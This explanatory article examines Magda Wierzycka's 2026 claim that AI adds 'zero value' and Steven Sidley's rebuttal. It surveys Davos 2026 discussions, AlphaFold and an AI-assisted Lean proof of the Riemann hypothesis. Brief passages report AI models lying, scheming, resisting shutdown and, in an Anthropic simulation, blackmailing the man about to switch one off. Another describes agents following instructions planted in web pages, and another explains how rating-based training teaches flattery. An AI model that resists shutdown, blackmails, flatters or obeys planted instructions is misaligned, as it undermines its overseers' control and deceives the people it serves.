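# Magda Wierzycka's claim that AI adds "zero value", and the replies to it

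## What did Magda Wierzycka say about AI, and how was she answered?

Magda Wierzycka is the founder and chief executive of Sygnia, a South African asset manager. In March 2026 she told a conference that artificial intelligence (AI) "adds zero value to the world". Steven Boykey Sidley, then a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg and a regular commentator on technology, replied on the radio that AI had already produced new science, new drugs and better schooling. The exchange was brief, and news sites repeated the same few quotations for the next three months. Wierzycka and Sidley disagree about how much good and harm AI does, but part of the quarrel comes from the words "value" and "AI", which they seem to have used in different senses.

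Wierzycka was born in Poland in 1969 to two doctors. She left with her family for Austria in 1982 and reached South Africa a year later. The family had $500 in the bank, according to Daily Investor's *From zero to R350 billion in twenty years*, and Adegboyega (2026) describes her as a refugee in *South Africa’s richest self-made woman says AI could harm humanity*. She trained as an actuary, a specialist in calculating financial risk, and worked for several investment firms. In 2006 she led the management buy-out that created Sygnia, according to her company biography in Sygnia's *Modern Investment Management*. The firm started with about R2 billion of its clients' money. By the end of September 2025 it was investing or administering R461.2 billion, roughly $29 billion, according to Sygnia's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). Wierzycka owns more than half of the company's shares.

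According to the guest notes to TechCentral's *Money just became native to the internet*, Sidley has been chief technology officer of a Fortune 500 company, a private equity investor, a videogame designer and a jazz musician, and has written eight books. Like Wierzycka, he works in investment, as a partner at Bridge Capital, where he heads the futures advisory. By November 2026 he had moved his academic title to Rhodes University. He had already been involved in public debate about AI. Daily Maverick (2025) billed him to close the first day of an AI event with a talk on utopian and dystopian forecasts for the technology, called "We're all gonna die".

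### The remarks and their sources

Wierzycka attended her first World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026 and came home alarmed. Moneyweb's *Magda Wierzycka’s alarming Davos insights on AI, global power shifts* summarises a television interview she gave soon afterwards, in which she talked about children forming "AI imaginary friends" and about eight men shaping humanity's fate.

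Wierzycka made her "delete button" remark before her "zero value" claim. Billionaires.Africa's *South African billionaire Magda Wierzycka despises AI but is launching a fund* (2026) quotes her from a February interview: "Delete the whole lot; this is not heading in a good direction for humanity." The site did not name the interviewer, which makes the quotation hard to trace. News of her plan for a fund to back South African AI start-ups came on 23 February. In iAfrica's *Sygnia CEO Launches Venture Capital Fund to Keep South African AI Startups* (2026), she again says that Davos had troubled her, this time because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would take over most of the work that people do for themselves.

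The famous remark is thinly sourced. Le Roux (2026), in *Sygnia’s Magda Wierzycka sparks fierce debate after saying AI adds zero value*, a report for the news service Eyewitness News, quoted six words, "adds zero value to the world", from a recent conference. Le Roux did not name the conference or report what she said before or after. Daily Investor's *Top South African CEO says AI adds zero value to the world* gives the same claim in the reporter's words, without saying where or when she made it. Three months later, News24's *Wierzycka stresses AI warning as Sygnia rallies on strong first-half results* (2026) placed the speech in March at an investment conference in Sandton, Johannesburg's financial district. It paraphrased her as saying that AI was bringing nothing good to the world.

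The name of this conference remains unknown, and no recording or transcript of the speech has turned up. It was not the government's South Africa Investment Conference, which also met in Sandton that month. President Ramaphosa addressed that conference on 31 March, according to The Presidency's *President Ramaphosa to address Sixth South Africa Investment Conference* (2026), more than two weeks after Le Roux's article appeared.

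Her longest account of her reasons comes from a podcast, *Conversations with Lelethu*. She said she had walked out of Davos thinking, "Delete it. Someone press a delete button or regulate against it." Daily Investor quoted several long passages verbatim, which makes them better evidence of her thinking than the conference fragment. But its report is undated and no recording of the episode has turned up, so it is unclear whether she spoke on the podcast before or after the conference.

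Sidley's side is easier to check because the audio is online, under the title *Syngnia CEO, Magda Wierzycka says that AI adds zero value*. He gave his answer to the presenter John Maytham on *Afternoon Drive*, a weekday programme on the Cape Town station CapeTalk. The recording has no broadcast date, but Sidley must have spoken by Thursday 12 March, because Le Roux's article went up at 06:48 on Friday 13 March and the programme starts at three in the afternoon.

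Daily Investor credits Sidley's words to 702, CapeTalk's sister station in Johannesburg, and its wording differs slightly, though the meaning is nearly the same. In Le Roux's version, AI's proponents are "praising it beyond its real manifestation"; in Daily Investor's, they are singing its praises beyond its real manifestation "right now". Either Sidley gave two interviews or two reporters transcribed one interview loosely.

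On 13 March Sygnia put Le Roux's article on its press page, including the headline and rebuttal. Sygnia routinely reposts outside coverage, and its press page for June alone has items from News24, Moneyweb, Business Day and Business Insider, so the repost doesn't show much. But the company probably would not have reprinted the quotation without a correction if its chief executive disputed it. The repost is therefore modest evidence that the six words were quoted accurately, and about the best available without a recording.

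Later reports changed the story in small ways. On the podcast, Wierzycka listed "cognitive dissonance" among the effects of AI. She seems to have meant no longer being able to tell the computer from the real world, though psychologists use the term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. iAfrica's report of the same passage gave the phrase as "cognitive decline", a different and more medical-sounding claim, and Billionaires.Africa repeated it in June as her own description.

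Four reports also refer to several critics of Wierzycka's remarks, but the only one they name is Sidley. Daily Investor and iAfrica both wrote that "experts" had pushed back. By June, Billionaires.Africa had reported a rebuttal from "South African academics", and Adegboyega had reported criticism from academics and technology advocates. Billionaires.Africa also mentions Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but only as someone who has argued separately that AI will bring abundance. Other people may well have objected to what Wierzycka said, but no second named critic has come to light.

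### Her reasons

Wierzycka shares the common worry about AI and jobs, but on the podcast she put other concerns first. She said AI was significantly affecting its users' mental health, and that at Davos she had listened to panels of behavioural psychologists who study children and had found the effect on them "extremely negative". In many cases, she reported, AI was replacing human relationships in children's lives. It was now their best friend, available around the clock and "telling you what you want to hear".

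This complaint is about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. It is also about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

She argued separately that people who use AI never learn to work through a problem and forget how to do it, because "You just type it in and get an answer." Researchers call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. Pocket calculators encourage it too, so her argument depends on the further claim that AI takes over so many kinds of thinking that people get too little practice. She asserted this without arguing for it.

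The last consequence she named was a loss of empathy, and for this one she explained how it would happen. She said that people who deal all day with a machine that agrees with them get less practice with real people, who have their own feelings and sometimes object.

Wierzycka was passing on claims she had heard from panels, and she named no psychologist or study in the passages that Daily Investor printed. The claims could still be right, but her authority as an investor adds nothing to them, so they have to be judged on other people's research.

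### Sidley's answer

Sidley called the claim of zero value "patently false". He said AI had already discovered new science and new drugs and had "powered schools that give better educational outcomes to children", and that there were too many instances to list. Neither Le Roux nor Daily Investor reports him naming a particular drug, discovery or school.

He then made a much bolder claim, telling CapeTalk that AI would produce a cure for cancer within about three years and that this alone would justify all the money spent. In Daily Investor's version, he calls the cure "almost guaranteed" and then "a certainty". Cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, so few oncologists would endorse a forecast of a single cure within three years.

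He defended AI but acknowledged serious problems with it. He told CapeTalk that programs can now generate videos that viewers cannot tell from real ones, so people should treat every online video as false until proven otherwise. He was most frightened by autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person deciding each time. He said early examples had appeared in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and that thinking hard about them made him want to curl up "at the bottom of my bed". He also accepted that translators were already losing work to AI. He was more hopeful about literature, music and dance, where he thought people would remain better than AI because great work needs a kind of novelty that is hard to specify in training.

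He also thought that AI's promoters praise it beyond what it currently does, and that the "doomsayers" exaggerate its dangers. Daily Investor reports that he included Altman among the promoters. In his view, people tend to overestimate a new technology over its first six months and underestimate it over the following decade. On balance, he said, the risks were "worth taking".

The two lists of dangers barely overlap. Wierzycka warns of lonely children, lazy minds and fading empathy, while he warns of fake videos, weapons and unemployed translators. In the quotations the reports carry, he does not answer her on companionship or empathy. They contradict each other outright only on education, where she says that children who use AI stop learning and he says that schools which use it get better results.

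### Gross value and net value

"Zero value" can mean zero gross value or zero net value. A technology's gross value is its total benefits, and its net value is those benefits minus its harms and costs.

Take an invented country in which, over one year, AI speeds up medical research by an amount worth R70 million and saves office workers time worth R30 million. In the same year it sets back children's schooling by R80 million and causes R50 million of psychological harm. Then

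gross value = 70 + 30 = R100 million

net value = 100 − (80 + 50) = −R30 million

The medical research alone is enough to disprove the claim that AI has zero gross value in this country, but it doesn't change the net figure. To change that, somebody has to show that the benefits are more than R100 million or that the harms are less than R130 million. If the harms were only R60 million, for example, the net value would be plus R40 million, while the gross value would still be R100 million.

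Sidley's examples support the easier claim, that AI's gross value is above zero, which is true if AI has helped to produce even one useful drug. When he says the risks are worth taking, he is making a claim about net value, and he bases it on the cancer cure. He called the cure certain, but his argument doesn't require that. In the invented country, a 5% chance of a cure worth R1 billion would add R50 million to the expected benefit, enough to raise the net value from minus R30 million to plus R20 million. But a 5% chance of R1 billion in damage from autonomous weapons, which he also fears, would cancel that gain.

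He also weighed the cure against "the money spent", which is what investors have put in, whereas Wierzycka's objection was about what happens to the children.

Taken literally, "adds zero value" means that AI has no benefits at all, and News24's paraphrase, that it does nothing good, is blunter still. Wierzycka's other statements don't fit that reading well. In February she warned that South Africa would end up importing the AI systems "that will actually drive our economy", a worry that makes little sense if she thinks AI is useless. In June she told the Moneyweb journalist Ryk van Niekerk, in *I wish I could press AI’s ‘delete’ button*, that she would still delete AI, "as much as you can talk about health breakthroughs, scientific breakthroughs", because of the concentration of wealth and power and the loss of jobs. There she is plainly weighing AI's benefits against its harms.

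The June interview came after three months of criticism, so she may have been retreating to a position that was easier to defend. The February remark is harder to explain that way, because nobody had challenged her yet. She most likely believes that the net value of AI is negative and used "zero" as a figure of speech. A net value of exactly zero would be a strange coincidence, and it would give nobody a reason to press delete.

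### Chatbots and scientific AI systems

The word "AI" is also ambiguous. Nearly everything Wierzycka objected to on the podcast concerns chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in conversation. A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text. These models produce text, and now often images, speech and computer code.

Such a model works by predicting what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, these probabilities are useless, so after "The capital of Poland is", the word "Warsaw" is no more likely than "cheese". During training, a computer compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next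 and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because these improve its predictions. To write, the program chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Most of these models use a design called the transformer, which lets the calculation for each new token draw on all the earlier ones and give more weight to the relevant ones. Eight researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. Wierzycka told van Niekerk that this was the very first paper written on AI, though the field was about sixty years old by 2017.

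A model with only this training just continues a text, so developers train it further on sample dialogues and on ratings of its answers to make it hold a conversation. This second stage gives Wierzycka's complaint about flattery some technical basis, because people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This training is a large part of how the systems behind ChatGPT went, as she put it in June, from "very poor mathematicians to brilliant mathematicians".

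Many of Sidley's examples are another kind of AI, scientific systems that people build or use for research. A program that predicts the shape of a protein takes in the protein's chemical sequence and returns a set of positions in space. It can't hold a conversation, and children won't befriend it. In an October 2026 column, Sidley described AI searching through huge numbers of virtual molecules and passing a few promising candidates to human scientists, who then make and test them. The notes to his August interview with TechCentral make the contrast with chatbots explicit, describing a discussion of what AI is doing to science and schooling "while everyone argues about chatbots".

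Chatbots and scientific AI systems overlap. A mathematician may use the large language model behind a chatbot to look for a proof, and a pupil may use the same model to avoid doing homework. "Delete the whole lot" would end both uses, whereas a rule about which chatbots children may use would not affect the mathematician or the drug researchers.

Whether Sidley's reply succeeds depends on what Wierzycka meant. His examples of drugs and discoveries refute her if she meant that no AI of any kind has done any good. But if she meant that chatbots do children more harm than good, only one of his three examples, the schools, is relevant.

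## What was said about AI at Davos in January 2026?

About 3,000 people from 130 countries went to Davos in January 2026 for the World Economic Forum's week of speeches, panels and private talks, according to a World Economic Forum podcast. Wierzycka was there for the first time.

In an interview quoted by Daily Investor, Wierzycka said everyone at Davos was "so excited" about AI and its potential, but the psychologists she heard thought its effect on children was extremely negative. She said her alarm was new and came from conversations she had there. According to Moneyweb's summary of her television interview, she had also come across warnings that AI and quantum computing might already have outpaced human oversight, and she spoke of empathy collapsing around the world. She said eight men are shaping humanity's fate, but Moneyweb did not name them.

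Nobody has documented which sessions Wierzycka attended. She names no panel or speaker in the interviews that reporters have quoted or transcribed, and some of what she heard may have come from private conversations. However, what other people said in Davos that week is well documented. Digital Watch, a site that covers technology policy, published transcripts of many sessions. They contain enough mangled names to suggest that software produced them, but they are clear enough to compare with her claims.

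### How excited was everyone?

Technology leaders made many statements that fit Wierzycka's first impression. Euronews (2026) reported that Elon Musk told the meeting AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and promised "abundance for all", with a robot for everyone and an end to poverty. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called AI exciting for Europe because the continent's manufacturers could help build AI infrastructure.

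Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more divided. In a clip on a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and might help to eradicate tropical diseases, then immediately raised its "immense and grave risks". His argument was more careful than the one Sidley made on the radio two months later, because he said that AI would help with a cure and, in the clip, gave no date.

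Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in the same podcast that the world would be in "uncharted territory" once AI could match people at almost everything. He thought that was five to ten years away, according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, told the magazine that systems trained only on text would never reach that level, because they also need to learn from the real world.

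Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage on 20 January. Samuele Ramadori watched them and said at a public debate the next day that both had clearly wished they could slow down, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2026). Ramadori is co-president of LawZero, a Montreal organisation that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio started to redesign AI models to be safe from the outset. He thought that commercial pressure and the race between the United States and China kept the two men from slowing down. So "everyone" was an overstatement, even about the people building the technology.

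Business leaders disagreed about how AI would affect jobs. After more than a dozen meetings with executives, an editor at Fortune (2026) reported predictions that ranged from AI replacing every job to a decade of job growth. Amodei was among those who expected AI to replace many jobs. Many of the executives also wanted to talk about using AI to grow, after a year of using it to cut costs.

The audience at a town hall on AI ethics on 22 January was less enthusiastic. The moderator, Mat Honan of *MIT Technology Review*, asked how much people trusted AI systems in their daily lives. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), 47% distrusted AI (39% "rather don't trust", 8% definitely) and 40% trusted it (32% "rather trust", 8% definitely). Honan did not say how many people voted or what the other 13% thought. Delegates who pick a session on ethics are also probably warier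 than most. Rachel Botsman, a writer on trust who sat on the panel, disliked the question because she trusts AI to do some things and not others.

Someone in that audience, whom the transcript doesn't name, had heard Joel Kaplan of Meta and Argentina's minister of deregulation argue the day before for letting AI proceed and dealing with any harms as they appeared. Nobody at that earlier session had said which harms they would watch for. The worried people, this person said, were now "sitting in this room separately from those people". That separation may be the best explanation of Wierzycka's two impressions, since a newcomer who attended both kinds of session could easily have found the investors thrilled and the psychologists appalled.

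### Children and their chatbots

Sherry Turkle, who spoke in the same public debate as Ramadori, made an argument so close to Wierzycka's that it could be its source. Turkle is a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has studied how people interact with computers for more than 40 years. She calls relationships with chatbots "artificial intimacy".

Turkle said a chatbot has never been small, frightened or ill, so it can offer only "pretend empathy", and it does not care what happens to its user when the conversation stops. She said people still start to feel that this is "empathy enough", and when a real person argues back, they decide they prefer the chatbot. She had seen this in her own studies, where very young children became more or less addicted to a life without friction. When the moderator asked what the harm was if chatbots left people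 happier and less lonely, Turkle replied that smoking and crack cocaine also make people happy.

Turkle described people who settle for less and lose patience with one another, but gave no measurement of empathy in the debate. Wierzycka went further in June, telling van Niekerk that "a decline in empathy levels" was already visible in children. She said she had heard this at Davos.

If Wierzycka heard only one psychologist speak about children that week, it was quite likely Jonathan Haidt. Haidt is a social psychologist at New York University and the author of *The Anxious Generation*, a book about what smartphones have done to childhood. On 21 January he appeared on a panel about loneliness and at a *TIME* magazine roundtable, and the next day he spoke from the floor at a session about thinking skills.

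At the loneliness panel he described what he called the saddest graph in his book, which shows the share of American 18-year-olds who agreed that their lives felt meaningless or had no purpose. The share stayed at around 8% or 9% until 2011, then doubled over the next eight to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on the Hyper Connected and the Hyper Lonely* (2026). Jenny Kim, a young software engineer on the panel, doubted that technology was the whole explanation and pointed to politics, education and the economy. She had moved home to Korea after studying in California and used digital platforms to keep up with friends abroad.

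Chatbots like ChatGPT can't have caused much of the rise, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the doubling was more or less complete. Haidt openly extrapolated his case against AI from social media. He told the session on thinking skills that letting children form relationships with AI was likely to be "devastating", and that people could know this "without even having to wait for the evidence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Defying Cognitive Atrophy* (2026). His forecast may be right, but Wierzycka made a stronger claim, that psychologists were "discovering" these effects in children.

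Adam Grant, the organisational psychologist who moderated the loneliness panel, thought that most young people in most developed countries would say they relied on an AI companion for emotional support, and that a minority of those users preferred it to a human being. He cited no survey, so his claim has to be checked against research on AI companions and empathy.

The best match for her "panels with behavioural psychologists" was outside the official programme, at Human Change House, a venue on the town's main street. It held ten discussions that week, most of them about children or families and technology, according to its events calendar. The organisers billed Haidt for *From Chatbot Suicides to AI Psychosis* alongside Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association and Zachary Stein of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, and promised "research-driven insights" into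 how chatbots can feed paranoia and weaken young people's grip on reality. That description would also fit Wierzycka's remark that users can no longer separate the computer from the real world.

Prinstein and Haidt were also listed as speakers for Human Change House's *The Disconnect Paradox*, a session about loneliness and the strain on families that 154 people attended. Its *Monetizing Attachment* session, about companies that compete for their users' affection, had 181 attendees. One of the speakers was Renée Cummings, a criminal psychologist at the University of Virginia. She also spoke at Human Change House on a panel about AI and childhood, which All Tech Is Human's *Renée Cummings to Speak at Davos with Four Events* (2026) listed for 19 January.

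The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Stranger Danger in the Age of AI* (2026), an article about her two talks, refers to early research on how young brains respond to digital devices in general but names no study of chatbots. The psychologists on the other panels may have presented the evidence on AI that Haidt did not offer in the official sessions, but no transcript of those panels has been found. Wierzycka could also have picked up the argument without attending a panel. The World Economic Forum's *How can we centre children’s best interests with safe and responsible innovation* (2026), published that month, warned that emotionally persuasive machines were replacing the human contact children need and dulling people's response to real empathy.

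### Handing over the thinking

Wierzycka's complaint that people just type in a question and get an answer was fairly common at Davos. The World Economic Forum's online article *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026) lists "Beware of AI shortcuts" first, explaining that the tedious tasks adults hand to AI are often the ones children learn from.

Botsman told the ethics town hall that people are bad at noticing when they have outsourced their thinking. She said she could already see the effects in students and colleagues, who worked faster and expected quicker answers but had less tolerance for doubt. To guard against this, she writes every first draft with pen and paper and consults AI only afterwards. She also described a 1970s study of bakers whose employers brought in machines. The bakers liked the shorter hours and had fewer burns, but within six months they felt unable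 to call themselves bakers, and some baked bread at home.

Anna Vignoles, a former professor of education who directs the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, spoke at the session on thinking skills. She said that all animals save energy where they can and that learning takes effort, so children will take any shortcut on offer. An adult who does this hands over a skill they already have, but a child may never acquire it. "You only get one shot at being five years old," she said. AI for schools therefore has to make pupils work harder, which is close to the opposite of what companies want from AI at work.

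Omar Abbosh, chief executive of the education company Pearson, conceded that pupils can now cheat on all their homework, a point Wierzycka would make in June. He proposed that pupils learn the material at home, with as much AI as they like, and solve problems in class, where a teacher can assess them. He also said that students who used Pearson's AI study tutors did better at the harder kinds of thinking. Pearson sells those tutors, so independent studies of learning are more reliable evidence.

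Carl Eschenbach, who ran the software company Workday, predicted the opposite of what Wierzycka fears. He expected AI to move into the background and free people from their screens, leaving more time for collaboration and empathy. William Hague, the former British foreign secretary who was moderating, asked why employers would spend their savings on that instead of employing fewer people. Eschenbach answered that companies should talk more about growth, which expresses his hope for what they will do but gives them little reason to do it.

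Hague had introduced the subject by saying there was little data on it. Vignoles's firmest evidence about young children concerned screens in general, which she said had already damaged their language skills. Like Haidt with his graph, she supported a warning about AI with evidence about an earlier technology.

### A handful of companies

Nobody in the transcripts mentions eight men. Ramadori counted Amodei and Hassabis among "probably five" of the biggest developers and later spoke of some 20 major technology companies, so the figure depends on the cutoff. Wierzycka may have heard her number in private or worked it out herself.

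The underlying worry was the concentration of power over AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, described to the ethics town hall how it came about. She said the methods behind today's chatbots go back to the 1980s, but they only worked once a few internet platforms, which had grown into near-monopolies in the 1990s and 2000s, held enough data and computing power. On her view, large language models dominate because of a business model, and other approaches to AI have lost out for reasons that have little to do with merit.

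In an example that bears directly on the dispute between Wierzycka and Sidley, Whittaker described an unnamed biotechnology company that was using AI and DeepMind's database of protein shapes to research cancer. She thought the work was risky but clearly good for society. She said the company could not raise its next round of funding because investors wanted a chatbot that would pay off sooner. If that is typical, chatbots are drawing money away from the kind of scientific AI that Sidley praises, but Whittaker offered it only as an anecdote about one company.

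Whittaker was also scathing about AI agents, which Wierzycka complained about in February. She said an agent that plans a birthday party needs access to its user's calendar, credit card, browser and private messages, and can't reliably tell the user's real wishes from instructions that someone else has planted in a web page or message. Her main concerns were privacy and security, but she also mocked the idea of a "magic genie" that does a person's living for them, which is much the same complaint as Wierzycka's.

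Several speakers may have given the warnings about human oversight that Moneyweb mentioned. Ramadori said that developers cannot look inside a model and explain why it gave a particular answer, and that some models had lied, schemed and tried to avoid being shut down. At the town hall, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns for AI safety, described a simulation by Anthropic in which a model blackmailed the man who was about to switch it off. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued the same day that AI is an agent that learns and decides for itself, whereas earlier inventions were tools.

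### Did anyone else want to delete it?

None of the speakers in the full transcripts of the ethics town hall, the session on thinking skills or the public debate asked for AI as a whole to be deleted. Even the angriest people there wanted something narrower. Somebody may have asked for it at one of the week's many other sessions or dinners, but these were the sessions where one would expect to hear it.

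Haidt came closest to Wierzycka's claim. He asked the optimists on the thinking-skills panel whether they would agree to keep AI "the hell out of childhood", but then made an exception for "very specific things that have been proven to work" and said he could see the benefits of a specialised tutor. Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth* reports that at the *TIME* roundtable he argued for delay and better habits and against total avoidance.

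Turkle wanted regulation to begin with chatbots for children and hoped parents would refuse to buy talking toys that run on AI. Tegmark proposed requiring safety approval for AI, as for medicines. He had also worked on a public statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that they can control it. Such a ban would apply to a system that did not yet exist and would not affect ChatGPT. Bengio suggested at the roundtable that governments could require AI developers to carry insurance.

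The organisations that campaign for children were milder still. UNICEF's *Davos 2026* (2026) called for AI that safeguards children and includes everyone. Cummings wanted companies to have a duty to warn users and a duty of care towards them, but she told the University of Virginia School of Data Science that AI in children's lives "is not going away". Even Human Change House's *Incentivizing the AI Future We Want Our Children to Inherit*, which listed concentration of power and psychological harm among the risks, said that carefully designed AI could be "an incredible gift" to the next generation.

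Whittaker said she would shut down Signal, her own app, rather than let people rely on it for privacy that AI agents had made impossible. No one on these panels threatened to shut down any other product.

Many others at Davos agreed with Wierzycka that someone should "regulate against" AI, but she alone called for a delete button and said that AI "cannot be allowed and cannot be deployed". Abbosh told Haidt that the genie was out of the bottle, whether people liked it or not. In June Wierzycka told van Niekerk the same thing, in the same words.

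## Has AI produced new science and new medicines?

Sidley said on the radio in March 2026 that AI had discovered new science and new drugs, but he gave no examples of either, so other people have to supply them. Most of the year's best-known results came after he spoke, and even if they support his claim, they don't show that it was well founded when he made it.

### The shapes of proteins

The best example available to him was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain is usually a few hundred amino acids long and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface, so a chemist who knows the shape has a much better idea of what to build.

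Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids from a gene, but working out the protein's shape from that order is hard. If each link in a chain of 100 could bend in only three ways, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros, which is too many for any computer to try. For decades biologists instead measured shapes in the laboratory, often by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. A single structure could take several years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google DeepMind. By 2020 biologists had measured about 170,000 structures.

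AlphaFold learned from those measurements. Given a new protein, it first compares it with similar proteins from other species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network uses many such clues to predict the position of every atom, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. A prediction takes minutes and is often about as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

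The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and the European biological data institute EMBL-EBI, now offers more than 260 million of these predictions for free. By November 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The work also earned a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*.

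The company also says that the first 200 million predictions would have taken hundreds of millions of years to obtain by experiment. It seems to have multiplied the number of proteins by a year or more each, and nobody would have bothered to measure most of them. John McGeehan, who used to direct a British centre for enzyme research, made a more informative comparison. He said AlphaFold did in a weekend what had taken his group months and years. Google DeepMind chose the quotation for its website, but many biologists tell similar stories.

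Researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions to make discoveries, although some people who download them only look at them. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Cell*, Victoria Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold to search for proteins that help a sperm attach to an egg. It predicted that a little-studied protein called Tmem81 joins two others on the sperm's surface. The team then found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. People chose the question and did the experiments, so it is generous to say that AI made the discovery, but they would have had trouble knowing where to look without AlphaFold. Sidley's claim about new science was true when he made it.

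### A proof that a computer checked

Sidley also said that AI was pushing the boundaries of mathematics, according to Le Roux. This was true in March, though the advances were fairly modest. The year before, a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a large language model first settled a somewhat famous open problem in May 2026. On 20 November that year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

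The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 with no exact divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628, or 130 too many. Mathematicians wanted to know how big the error could get for much larger numbers.

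In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the error to a function that begins as an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where it equals zero control the error in the prime count. Riemann guessed that all of these points, leaving aside a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly ½. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 what would follow if he was right. Writing π(x) for the true number of primes up to x, the error for every x from 2,657 upwards obeys

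|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. For a million the right-hand side comes to about 550, comfortably above the actual error of 130. People could check particular cases like this one by counting, but until November nobody could guarantee the bound for every x.

Alpöge released code rather than an ordinary paper. He wrote it in Lean, a program that mathematicians use to write proofs a computer can check. Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that day that the code ran to 17 million lines and that Alpöge put the proof at more than 250,000 pages. At that length, no one was going to look for mistakes by reading it.

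An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". Every step has to apply a stated rule to something already established. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, rejects any step that does not follow. It checks steps from people and from AI in the same way, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

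The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless programmer could leave out the word "positive". In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, proving something true but less interesting than advertised, is a practical problem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

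For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers had dealt with this within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and number theorists had reviewed it there long before Alpöge's proof existed. Two separate programs compared that statement with the final theorem in his code and found them identical, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people also ran all of the code through Lean without errors.

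Lean had recently turned out to have a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through. The volunteers therefore also ran the proof through several other checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

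Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda went through the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas the proof depends on and found no error. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same program had taken less than 28 minutes on another machine. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which also passed.

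So the proof is correct, but its usefulness is more open to question. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, objects that mathematicians want proofs for the ideas in them, which they can share and build on, and that a proof nobody can follow supplies none. That is a fair objection for now. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems, but at 265 pages it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it states without fully proving. But "empty" goes too far, because hundreds of papers had worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those results no longer depend on an assumption. People may also find ideas in the proof as they work through Rubinstein's shorter version.

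AI's share of the credit is harder to judge. Alpöge guided the work, at least in the earlier stages. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also been circulating a 900-page draft proof that he wrote without AI. Experts were still reading it in late November. If the proof holds up, people would have had the result fairly soon anyway.

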